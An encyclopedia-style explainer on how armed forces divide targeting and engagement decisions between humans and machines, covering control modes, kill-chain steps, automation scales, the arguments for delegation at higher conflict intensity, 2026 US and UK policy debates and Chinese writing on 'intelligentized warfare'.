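# Division of control between humans and machines in military operations across conflict intensities

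## The three modes of control and the range of conflict

The division of control between humans and machines is how an armed force splits planning, steering, searching for targets and deciding to fire between its people and its computers. Software already sorts surveillance images, recommends targets, flies drones through jamming and, in some weapons, picks the object to strike. Officers, engineers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about how much of this work people should hand over. They also disagree about whether that amount should change as an operation moves from peacetime duties towards large-scale combat, meaning sustained fighting between the main forces of capable states.

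### Three ways of sharing the work

In the human-led mode, people make each significant decision, and machines sense, sort, calculate or recommend. For example, an analyst works through a computer-ranked list of possible targets and passes one to an officer for approval.

In the hybrid mode, people and machines each decide some steps, and a person approves the use of force or can veto it. Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones of this kind in June 2026, according to Outlook India (2026). An operator selects the incoming drone and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself to the target and attacks it.

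In the machine-led mode under human direction, people set the aim, area, time and limits, and machines choose and carry out the individual actions. This mode predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar emitters by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition.

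The three names are descriptive labels, not agreed doctrine, and related terms are also unsettled. Palmer, in *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming*, the winning essay of a 2024 US Air Force doctrine contest, observed that no doctrinal framework existed for using such technologies at the operational level of war, where commanders run whole campaigns. Just Security complains more broadly that different groups attach different meanings to "autonomous weapons", and that some of the competing terms describe technical capacity while others describe policy. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states agreed on the basic elements of a definition of these weapons only in September 2026, and in November they set up a two-year process to develop an instrument whose legal status is still open.

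A mode describes a function, and any force performs many functions at once. On a warship, for example, patrol planning may be hybrid, with software drafting options that officers amend and choose between. Navigation may be machine-led, with a computer steering the ship along the chosen route and avoiding other traffic without human approval. Missile launch may still be human-led, requiring the captain's order. Calling the whole ship "autonomous" or "not autonomous" would hide these differences.

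US policy makes similar distinctions. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. They cover weapons but not unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or any system that is not a weapon, however autonomous. They also allow for one weapon having both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, but no revised text appears to have been made public.

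A weapon can also be capable of more autonomy than its owner allows. The American company Anduril makes the Altius family of drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in if something goes wrong. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. If both accounts are right, nearly the same hardware could be used in any of the three modes, and the mode would depend on the settings, the orders and the crew's training.

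### The kill chain, step by step

Militaries break an attack into a sequence of steps called the kill chain. NATO (2016), in the national reservations to its targeting doctrine, lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. A shorter version drops "exploit" and replaces "target" with "choose". A typical division of the work looks like this.

| Step | Human-led | Hybrid | Machine-led under human direction |
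|---|---|---|---|
| Find: detect a possible target | People point the sensors and study the output; machines flag anomalies | Machines search and alert; people set priorities | Machines search the area, for the time that people have set |
| Fix: locate and identify it | Machines measure position and suggest an identity; a person confirms it | Machines identify clear cases; people settle doubtful ones | Machines match sensor readings to a target profile that people approved |
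| Track: keep hold of it | Machines plot movement; a person watches | Machines hold the track and shift sensors as needed | Machines track and pass targets between vehicles |
| Choose: decide to attack it, and with what | A person decides, perhaps from a ranked list | Machines pair target and weapon; a person approves or can veto | Machines select among the permitted targets |
| Engage: carry out the attack | A person fires; the munition may home in on its target | Machines time and guide the shot after approval, or fire unless a person stops them | Machines fire within the limits |
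| Assess: judge the result | A person studies the damage and decides whether to strike again | Machines estimate damage; a person decides on a second strike | Machines estimate damage and attack again or move on; people review the record |

Most of the disputes concern the fix and choose steps. Italy, in its reservation to the NATO text, held that in dynamic targeting forces obtain positive identification at the fix step. This matters for hybrid systems because a human decision at the choose step is only as good as the information behind it. If a machine has already labelled an object as a tank, the officer who later approves the attack is choosing among objects labelled as tanks, and an error made two steps earlier may never be discussed.

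The US directive draws the line at the same step. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon remains semi-autonomous even if machines acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, provided that an operator selects the targets. Missiles that lock on to a target after launch also qualify if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only targets the operator selected.

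Much depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example and expressly excludes a general class, such as a model of tank. In a hard case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the area. An operator did select those tanks, but as a formation that no longer exists, and the drones would have to judge which vehicles had belonged to it. The exclusion of general classes rules out attacking a tank just because it is the right model, but it does not settle what happens when a group breaks up, as is fairly common in a battle of movement.

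The time available also shapes the chain. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* separates deliberate targeting, where there is enough time to add a target to a planned schedule of strikes, from dynamic targeting, where there is not. It warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones. A bridge, though fixed, can require a dynamic attack if an enemy column is about to cross it. Commanders who have a week to study a target can keep every row of the table under human control. The pressure to move towards the right-hand column comes mainly from targets that appear and vanish within minutes.

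### Loops, levels and stages

The best-known terms for human control describe a person's position relative to a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and stop an engagement that will otherwise go ahead. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop an engagement once the weapon is active. Palmer describes this last arrangement as one with no human involvement in the process. That overstates most real cases, because a person still decided to launch the weapon and chose where to launch it.

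Air defence illustrates the difference between having people in the loop and on the loop. In Palmer's account of current US practice, people are in the loop at each step: one authority identifies a suspect drone, another commits an aircraft or missile battery against it, and an engagement authority permits the shot. This arrangement works against one drone but comes under strain when there are many in different places. Palmer proposes that the commander could then announce a switch to on-the-loop control, through standing instructions or by voice, much as units already follow a weapons control status that sets when they may fire. The machine would make the engagement decisions, and the commander would override any wrong ones.

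The loop terms correspond only loosely to the three modes. Human-led attacks keep a person in the loop. Hybrid attacks may have a person in or on the loop, because the hybrid mode includes both approval and veto. In machine-led attacks, people are out of the loop for the individual engagement, though they may still be able to recall the whole force. The terms are also of little use for describing planning, supply or navigation, which don't involve firing weapons. Outlook India adds that the terms are not universally agreed legal categories.

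The table above and American policy classify some weapons differently, which often causes confusion. Just Security matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. But the Pentagon's directive counts an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous, since it can select and engage targets without further input after activation. A missile-defence system with an officer ready to stop it is therefore hybrid in the table but autonomous in American policy. People who agree on how such a system works can still disagree about whether it is an autonomous weapon.

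Engineers have used finer scales for decades. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the version later researchers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts first and always informs the person afterwards. It also acts first at levels 8 and 9, but informs the person only on request at level 8 and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

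Levels 1 to 4 correspond roughly to the human-led mode, 5 and 6 to the hybrid mode, and 7 to 9 to the machine-led mode. Level 10 fits none of the modes because it leaves no human direction. The fit is also imperfect because the ten levels describe who acts at the moment of decision but not the limits that people set beforehand. A level 7 weapon that searches for warships for one hour in an empty stretch of sea gives its commander far more control over the outcome than one that operates in a city for a week.

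Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens improved on the single scale in 2000. They divided any task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action) and argued that designers can automate each stage to a different level. In the kill chain, finding and tracking are mostly acquisition, fixing and assessing are mostly analysis, and choosing and engaging correspond to decision and action. A targeting database may be highly automated in the first two stages and hardly at all in the last two. With a homing missile, by contrast, people find, identify and choose the target, and the machine carries out the attack. A single label for a weapon, let alone an army, omits most of this detail. The researchers wanted designers to judge a proposed level of automation first by its effects on the operator, such as workload, awareness of the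 situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

### Advice from machines and attacks by machines

Public debate focuses mainly on two kinds of system, which reports often confuse. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or plans, but a person decides whether to act on them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as summarised by Outlook India, such a weapon uses sensors to detect features like heat, shape, movement or speed and compares them with a stored target profile. The weapon uses force whenever it finds a match.

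Artificial intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for an autonomous weapon. A drone that uses AI to steer by onboard cameras when jamming blocks its satellite signal may still need an operator to approve its target, while a much simpler device without AI can be autonomous if it selects its own targets.

In 2026, US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, or about one every 86 seconds. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with helping to reach that pace. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared strikes well in advance. But the pace shows why a system that only advises can still change what a human decision amounts to.

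The evidence for autonomous attack is thinner. A Ukrainian drone developer, which has a commercial interest in such claims, claimed in June 2026 that ten drones had lost their communications link and then found and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves. The following month a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a *New York Times* investigation described by Outlook India, people directed the drone towards the station and onboard software then appeared to select the exact target, probably the propane tanks. That finding relies on Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If they are right, the strike is a small-scale example of the machine-led mode. As recently as 2019, *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues) reported that the AI advances relevant to American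 defence lay largely in fields that kept a human in or on the loop.

Some newer software is hard to classify as either advice or attack. Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions alongside human staff. According to Just Security, it is unclear where these would fall in the Pentagon's categories. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only nominates targets, however many, appears to be exempt from the senior review that many autonomous weapons must pass.

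### The range of conflict

US joint doctrine, the guidance shared by the American services, sorts strategic relationships into cooperation, competition below armed conflict, and armed conflict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Competition Continuum* (2019) set out this scheme. The Lightning Press' *Conflict Continuum*, a reference page from a commercial military publisher, records that the June 2022 edition of the main operations manual adopted it in place of an older "conflict continuum". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Concept for Integrated Campaigning* proposes the idea to replace an "obsolete peace/war binary" and stresses that the conditions are not mutually exclusive. For example, two states can patrol together against pirates in one sea while contesting each other's claims in another.

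According to The Lightning Press' *Army Strategic Contexts*, the US Army adapts the scheme by folding cooperation into competition and adding *crisis* between competition and armed conflict, to cover the special difficulties ground forces face during that transition.

These categories describe relationships between states and other actors, not the intensity of fighting. The Lightning Press' *Competition Continuum* separates the two in its summary of the doctrine, where operations "vary in purpose, scale, risk, and intensity" across the continuum. Writers on automation tend to use "conflict intensity" for a mix of at least four things: the amount of violence, the tempo (how quickly decisions must be made to have any effect), the stakes and the strength of the opponent. A rough placement of familiar operations shows how weakly these four are correlated.

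| Operation | Place on the continuum | Violence | Tempo | Stakes for the state | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | Cooperation | Little or none | Often fast | Low | None |
| Peacekeeping | Cooperation, with some competition | Low, with outbreaks | Mostly slow | Low to moderate | Armed groups |
| Counterinsurgency | Armed conflict | Moderate and prolonged | Slow, except under ambush | Moderate | Weak, hard to identify |
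| Limited strikes | Armed conflict, briefly | Short and concentrated | Slow to plan, fast to execute | Depends on who can retaliate | Varies |
| City battle against a weaker enemy | Armed conflict | Very high | Often slow | Moderate | Weak |
| Nuclear crisis | Crisis | Very little | Days, or minutes after a warning | Highest | Very strong |
| Large-scale combat | Armed conflict | Very high | Fast, in many places | Very high | Strong |

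The nuclear crisis is the clearest exception to the pattern. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, though enemy fire killed only one American pilot. The crisis had higher stakes than anything else in the table but less violence than a week of heavy fighting in a counterinsurgency.

A siege, by contrast, can be highly destructive and still give commanders time to decide. Iraqi forces and their allies needed about nine months, from October 2016 to July 2017, to retake Mosul from the Islamic State group. The destruction was immense, but the defenders had no air force and could not easily leave, so commanders could often study a building for hours or days before ordering a strike on it. An infantry squad that met gunfire on a staircase in the same city had no such time. Tempo varied between tasks within a single battle, and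 so did the difficulty of discrimination, which means telling lawful military targets from civilians, protected persons and friendly forces.

Whether machines should take over more as conflict intensifies depends on which aspect of the conflict intensifies. High tempo is a reason to automate, because a person may be too slow to approve each shot at a salvo of missiles. High stakes may be a reason to limit automation, since a wrong decision does more harm. Heavy violence among civilians makes identification harder without necessarily shortening the time to decide. An opponent that can jam radio links can shift more control to the machine even when events move slowly.

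*Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, a paper by US Army researchers (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), draws on earlier work by Metcalfe, Perelman and colleagues. That work holds that the right partnership between people and AI depends on the complexity of the task, the time available for the decision and the certainty of the information. Of these, only decision time is part of intensity as defined above. The paper rejects both software that merely assists the existing staff and software that replaces it. It sketches a planning suite that would generate and revise courses of action while officers correct them and make the final selection. The suite is still a vision, illustrated with fictional soldiers, so it shows what army researchers want but does not yet provide evidence that the approach works.

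### Where the positions part

Most participants in this debate accept that machines should do some of the work. Those who favour more machine control in heavier fighting argue that once the enemy's machines decide faster than people can, the enemy can exploit the delay caused by each human approval. Those who would choose the mode by task and surroundings reply that tempo differs between functions in the same battle, and that clutter, uncertainty and the consequences of an error matter as much. Others hold that a person must decide on the use of force at every intensity, often citing the contested standard of meaningful human control. Their objection is legal and moral, so for them the need for speed does not settle the question.

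Part of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether a person supervising a fast system can exercise a veto, or whether automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, reduces the veto to a formality. Others are how weapons behave once jamming has cut them off from their operators, whether machine control makes a crisis more likely to turn into a war, and whether commanders who relax their control during the worst of the fighting can regain it when the violence subsides.

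## The case for giving machines more control as fighting intensifies

The ministers, officers and theorists who want machines to take over more work in heavier fighting make four arguments: machines react faster than people, radio links fail, a large war involves more targets and weapons than people can handle, and an opponent may hand decisions to machines first. These arguments are independent of each other, and they concern different aspects of intensity, so they do not all apply to the same operations.

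### Tempo beyond human reaction

The tempo argument is clearest at sea. A ship's radar cannot detect objects hidden by the curve of the earth, so a low-flying missile stays hidden until it is close. Allowing for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, the detection range in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, the range is about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 m/s covers it in about 31 seconds.

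Suppose an officer takes 10 seconds to examine each missile and approve a shot at it, one missile at a time. Nine approvals fit into the slower missile's 92 seconds and three into the faster missile's 31. But an approval in the last few seconds is useless, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile. Suppose also that the interceptor averages 900 m/s and must hit the missile at least 2 km from the ship. The slower missile reaches that point about 85 seconds after detection and the interceptor takes about 2 seconds to get there, so the last useful launch is at about 83 seconds. For the faster missile, it is at about 26 seconds.

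| Condition | Missiles at 300 m/s | Missiles at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that fit before impact | 9 | 3 |
| Approvals that fit if the interceptor must hit 2 km out | 8 | 2 |
| The same, after 10 seconds to confirm what the radar has seen | 7 | 1 |
| Missiles that the crew can shoot at twice, with an approval for each shot | 3 | 0 |

The last row matters because interceptors often miss. Against the faster missile, the crew confirms the track at 10 seconds and approves a shot at 20. The interceptor meets the missile about 5 km from the ship. If it misses, the ship has about 5 seconds left, which is not enough time for the crew to approve another shot. A computer that needed one second for each decision could still fire again.

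The result assumes that one officer examines one missile at a time. A captain could approve shots at a whole salvo at once, but nobody would then examine each missile, which is already close to delegation. A navy can also gain time with better sensors. A radar aircraft at 3,000 m would see the same missile from about 235 km, giving the crew about 13 minutes against the slower missile and more than 4 against the faster one. The ship can use that time only if something else can guide its interceptors beyond the ship's horizon and the aircraft survives. In large-scale combat, a capable enemy will try to shoot the aircraft down.

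A witness told a UK House of Lords committee that against threats such as hypersonic missiles "there is no way of having a human in the loop". In the self-published essay *Strategic Discontinuity in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Wu (2025) argues more broadly that people become bottlenecks wherever fighting runs at machine speed, because machines decide in 1 to 50 milliseconds and humans take seconds to minutes. But he offers no combat data to show how much of a war would run at that speed. Even at slower speeds, as in the ship example, people become a bottleneck when a salvo requires more approvals than they have time to give.

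Several other operations have the same structure, including the defence of bases against rockets and drone swarms, some electronic warfare and network defence, and the use of small launchers on armoured vehicles to shoot down anti-tank rockets, where the crew may have half a second. In all of these, the enemy determines how much time there is to respond, a late decision is as bad as none, and the incoming threat is fairly easy to recognise by how it moves or behaves.

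Most attacks are less urgent than defending a ship. A commander who plans to strike a bridge, besiege a town, enforce a blockade or raid an insurgent's house can usually wait, and loses an opportunity rather than a ship if the decision comes late. Attacks on tanks or mobile rocket launchers fall in between, since the target may leave within minutes. Even drone defence sometimes allows time for a human check. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, describes a hypothetical attack in which a warship destroys some of the drones approaching an island base but others slip past. The ship's data then passes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat.

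Some of the time pressure also comes from a force's own machines. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* warned that software that finds targets much faster than people can may leave soldiers minutes or seconds to judge each one. Automating the search for targets would then create the shortage of time that is used to justify automating the choice of which to attack. Supporters can fairly reply that a rocket launcher about to drive away leaves little time to decide, whether a person or a machine found it, but this argument is much weaker for a building that will still be there tomorrow.

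### Loss of communications

A commander with plenty of time still cannot approve an attack by a drone that has lost contact. Jamming, damaged relays and hills break radio links, and seawater blocks most radio signals, so an underwater vehicle may be out of contact for much of its mission even in peacetime. Designers can make a vehicle that loses contact stop or go home, let it finish the last task a person approved, or let it look for new targets by itself.

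Those who favour the last option point out that if every drone must turn back when its link fails, the enemy can defeat a whole fleet with jammers, which may cost much less than the drones. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

This argument is stronger against more technically skilled opponents, and depends much less on the amount of violence. An insurgent group with rifles and roadside bombs rarely jams signals over a wide area, but two major powers might jam each other heavily in a crisis before anyone has fired.

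The risk of losing the link to a drone supports less delegation than it first seems to. If an operator has already picked out a bunker, the drone only has to steer to it after the link fails. It needs to choose a target itself only when it must search for something that moves, or when its owner sends it out without a target. Losing the link also prevents the operator from stopping a mistake, so people have to set all the limits before launch.

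### More targets and weapons than people can handle

A large war also produces more work than a headquarters can get through. The usual example is the American strikes on Iran in 2026, which hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But arithmetic suggests that approval isn't the main obstacle. If one analyst can check a target in half an hour, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or about 21 analysts working around the clock. At three hours per target, the number rises to 125, which is large but feasible for a major command. Extra staff can relieve this kind of shortage, but they can't help an officer who has only 16 seconds left.

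The argument is stronger for weapons than for lists of targets. Most small attack drones need a pilot each, so an army that wants 5,000 in the air at once would need 5,000 pilots. In *The Defence Investment Plan*, the UK Ministry of Defence committed over £5bn to autonomous systems by 2030, arguing that cheap, precise weapons in large numbers now dominate war. The ministry wants an army ten times more lethal, but its target for regular strength is only 76,000. Longer-range missiles and better sensors account for some of the planned increase, but each soldier will also have to direct many more weapons. One person can't steer 50 drones by hand but can give them an area, a list of permitted targets and a time limit, which is the machine-led mode. The ministry has made swarms one of four priorities for its new AI taskforce, which has £100m over four years.

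Critics reply that fast processing is a poor measure of success. According to UK Defence Journal, a study of British targeting warns that setting a goal of a certain number of targets in a given time can increase lethality at the expense of human judgement. In January 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence named 26 companies to develop software for the "decide" part of Asgard, the army's targeting programme. Chris Cole of the campaign group Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly, in *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, that faster targeting decisions erode oversight and will inevitably kill more civilians.

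"Inevitably" is too strong, since software can look for errors that tired people miss. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that an automatic comparison with public maps could flag a suspicious entry for a person to review. Such a check is a reason to give analysts better tools, but it does not by itself support letting the machine approve the strike.

### Opponents who delegate first

Suppose two navies require an officer's approval for every shot. Both lose time, and neither gains an advantage. If one navy drops the requirement, the other has to follow or accept slower defences. Each may prefer that both keep the rule, but neither can trust the other to keep it without some way to check the other's software. An inspector cannot easily tell from the outside whether a missile battery is waiting for a human order.

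Britain's 2025 strategic defence review assumed that restraint would be one-sided. Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* records that an MP quoted the review in parliament as finding that Britain's competitors are unlikely to keep to common ethical standards. Wu adds that when survival depends on speed, governments may feel compelled to strike first or to delegate decisions to machines earlier. He treats this as both a danger to stability and a reason to adapt.

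This argument has the least direct evidence of the four. Governments seldom know how much freedom an opponent's machines have, and what Chinese or Russian officers write about future war may differ from what their forces do. The argument also depends on delegation working. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, argues that enemies will exploit a force's reliance on autonomy, for example by corrupting training data or feeding its sensors misleading inputs. If an opponent's drones attack decoys or their own side, copying them would be a mistake. The argument does support building and testing a machine-led mode in advance, because a force that has never done so cannot adopt one in the middle of a battle.

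### American doctrine and the new command

Tempo, volume and fear of the opponent all appear in the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which sets out how the American services jointly decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg disclosed it in June in a report that NDTV carried. The doctrine isn't classified, but the most recent public edition dates from 2018.

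A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Human monitoring with the power to intervene would count as the hybrid mode. Complete autonomy would count as machine-led at most, and only if people had set the limits. The AI might initiate a search, a request for satellite pictures or a missile launch, and these need very different supervision.

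The doctrine also directs the military to take care "to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and it leaves commanders responsible for what happens in their areas. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites a further Bloomberg finding that some staff at US Central Command had relied too much on the AI in their targeting software. Nobody has confirmed that the software chose the school, and Bloomberg could not tell whether the doctrine reflects lessons from the Iran war.

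A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement is about the present, so it is compatible with the new chapter, which describes a possible future. But the official did not define "critical". The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find and fire on incoming missiles without a separate human order for each one, so the statement holds only if such older automation does not count as AI.

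Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth took the volume argument further on 30 September 2026, when he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained the planners' memorandum of 30 November and published its main points on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The planners intend to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December and to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027. A command of this type needs legislation, but according to the memorandum, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

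The approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems while "winning the cost exchange", or making each exchange of weapons more expensive for the enemy. As Vincent quotes it, the mission covers supply, organisation and money but not who approves an attack, so the command could in principle run a large drone force in any of the three modes. In practice, large numbers would add to the pressure on pilots. In *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, a human rights expert told Common Dreams that a sole focus on maximum lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians.

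### The British debate of 2026

Since June 2022 Britain has required "context appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). In a statement that Article 36 published as *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, campaigners welcomed the admission that weapons without such involvement would be unacceptable, but complained of a lack of detail. In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked how the ministry would explain the phrase to the officers who had to apply it. Four years later the phrase can still cover anything from approving each shot to deciding where and when to switch a weapon on.

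Two separate reviews became entangled in 2026. In February the UK Ministry of Defence issued a call for evidence, *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), asking companies which safety and operating rules added cost or delay to developing, testing and deploying these systems. The call does not mention the rule on human involvement. The argument about that rule became public at the end of May, when the *Financial Times* reported that some officials wanted more freedom to let weapons select targets without a person.

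Al Carns, then armed forces minister, made the main argument for change at a drone conference in Riga. He accepted that a person should normally be in the loop but wanted to be able to remove that person when necessary because, as Semafor quotes him, "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". He added that some British missiles can already fly towards a target, identify it and attack with little human involvement in certain phases, according to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*. *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek news site in.gr, reports that he insisted none of this contradicts government policy.

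Whether he is right depends on what the undefined phrase means. A missile battery that an officer has switched to automatic for an hour satisfies the rule if "context" includes the speed of an attack, but not if someone must judge each target. Carns was asking for a reserve capability, not for machine control as the normal practice. That is easier to defend, but it leaves open who would decide when to use it, and on what evidence.

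The rule has stayed the same under a new government. Over the summer, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting became defence secretary (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). The investment plan promised a policy framework for the responsible use of AI. In August, Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the government has "doubled down" on military AI without enough testing or transparency.

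Another defence minister, Luke Pollard, gave the clearest recent statement on the use of force. In a parliamentary answer reported by UA.News in *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, he repeated the 2022 wording. He added that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that weapons that detect, select and engage targets must provide for human involvement. He also confirmed that Britain had joined the consensus at the United Nations on preparing a new instrument, though it had previously considered existing law sufficient. The government does not appear to have adopted Carns's proposal, but its wording is loose enough that it might already allow what he proposed.

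### From missiles to people

Opponents of delegation reply that the case for letting machines shoot down missiles is not enough to justify letting them kill people. An object skimming the waves at 300 m/s is almost certainly a missile, with nobody aboard, and if the ship's computer destroys it by mistake, the harm is usually small. A man carrying something long across a field may be a soldier, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender, and a sensor can't tell which from his speed and shape. Attacking troops can also often hold fire, whereas the ship cannot postpone its decision.

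Defenders of delegation respond that many military targets are large machines with people inside, such as warships, radars and rocket launchers, and that navies have long fired missiles that find a ship by themselves at the end of their flight. They add that attack and defence overlap, because the surest way to stop a second salvo may be to destroy the launcher and its crew before they reload. They also say that commanders can confine a weapon to a place and time in which few civilians are likely to be present, and that it is fair to compare machines with real soldiers under fire. Wu argues that overload, stress and fragmentary information regularly lead people to misidentify targets even when they are formally in control.

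The comparison with soldiers is reasonable, but it requires measurements from the conditions in which the weapon will be used. ARI warns that a targeting program trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another, with no sign of the change. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, has argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

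The other answers are more convincing when the targets are equipment than when they are people on foot. They reasonably support machine-led attacks on warships in open sea, or on launchers in an area that civilians have left. When the target is infantry in a town, the enemy may move just as fast and jam just as heavily, but the machine would still have to distinguish fighters from residents, and wounded fighters from those taking cover.

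## Chinese military writing on the move from human-led to machine-led war

Since the late 2010s, officers and researchers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have debated a future form of war that they call "intelligentized warfare". One group at the PLA's National Defense University defines it as war supported primarily by AI technologies and methods. Most of these writers expect machines to do much of the fighting while people continue to direct the war.

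The debate takes place largely in newspaper and journal articles by individuals, who often contradict one another. Iida surveyed the debate for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022). *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by the American research organisation CNA, draws on 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020.

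### A theory of how war changes

The idea rests on a theory of history in which each way of producing goods brings its own way of fighting. In Li Minghai's version, which Iida summarises, agrarian societies fought with spears and swords, industrial ones with tanks and aircraft, and information-age ones with superior information. Intelligentized warfare follows when AI takes over calculation from the human brain. The PLA's established term for the information-age form is "informatized warfare", in which a force uses its information advantage to fight efficiently and paralyse the enemy's command.

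Writers disagree about how sharply war will change. Some compare AI with gunpowder and the steam engine, while Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of a PLA infantry college, call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Iida suggests that they disagree partly because their forecasts for AI differ. War would change fundamentally if AI soon matched or surpassed human intelligence, but gradually if it remained an aid to its users.

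### Machines in front, people in the rear

In informatized warfare, a commander's computers collect, process and send information. Xu Chunlei and colleagues expect them to become a "command brain" that works with the human brain throughout a decision. PLA writers call this human-machine joint decision-making. Li Minghai would give machines the heavy calculation, because they are fast, precise and tireless, and leave people the high-level decisions that require creativity. But he thinks neural networks may one day make strategic decisions with no human involvement. That would go beyond the machine-led mode, in which people still set the aim.

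At the front, unmanned vehicles would replace soldiers as the main fighting force. Li Fenglei, of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, calls this "machine-led warfare". People would withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns (linked operations with a common aim), while machines carried out the tactics. Other writers expect swarms of up to thousands of cheap drones that combine reconnaissance, jamming and attack. These swarms could keep working after losing some of their drones. Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming expect unmanned systems to search for targets and tell friend from foe on their own.

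People can move away from the front without delegating decisions to machines. A drone pilot in a bunker 20 km behind the line still chooses and attacks each target. If people in the rear must approve every strike, the war Li Fenglei describes is hybrid, despite its name. Li wants a network through which people in the rear can control the scattered machines, which suggests that people would keep supervising them for as long as the network survives jamming.

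### Stages of technical development

These expectations form a three-stage scheme. At first, manned forces lead and unmanned forces assist. Later, the roles reverse. Finally, people set the rules and machines act. The scheme is usually linked to Wu Mingxi, a Chinese arms-industry researcher (not the Wu quoted earlier on machine speed), but neither the attribution nor the exact wording is certain, so it is safer to treat the scheme as a summary of a common expectation than as one author's doctrine.

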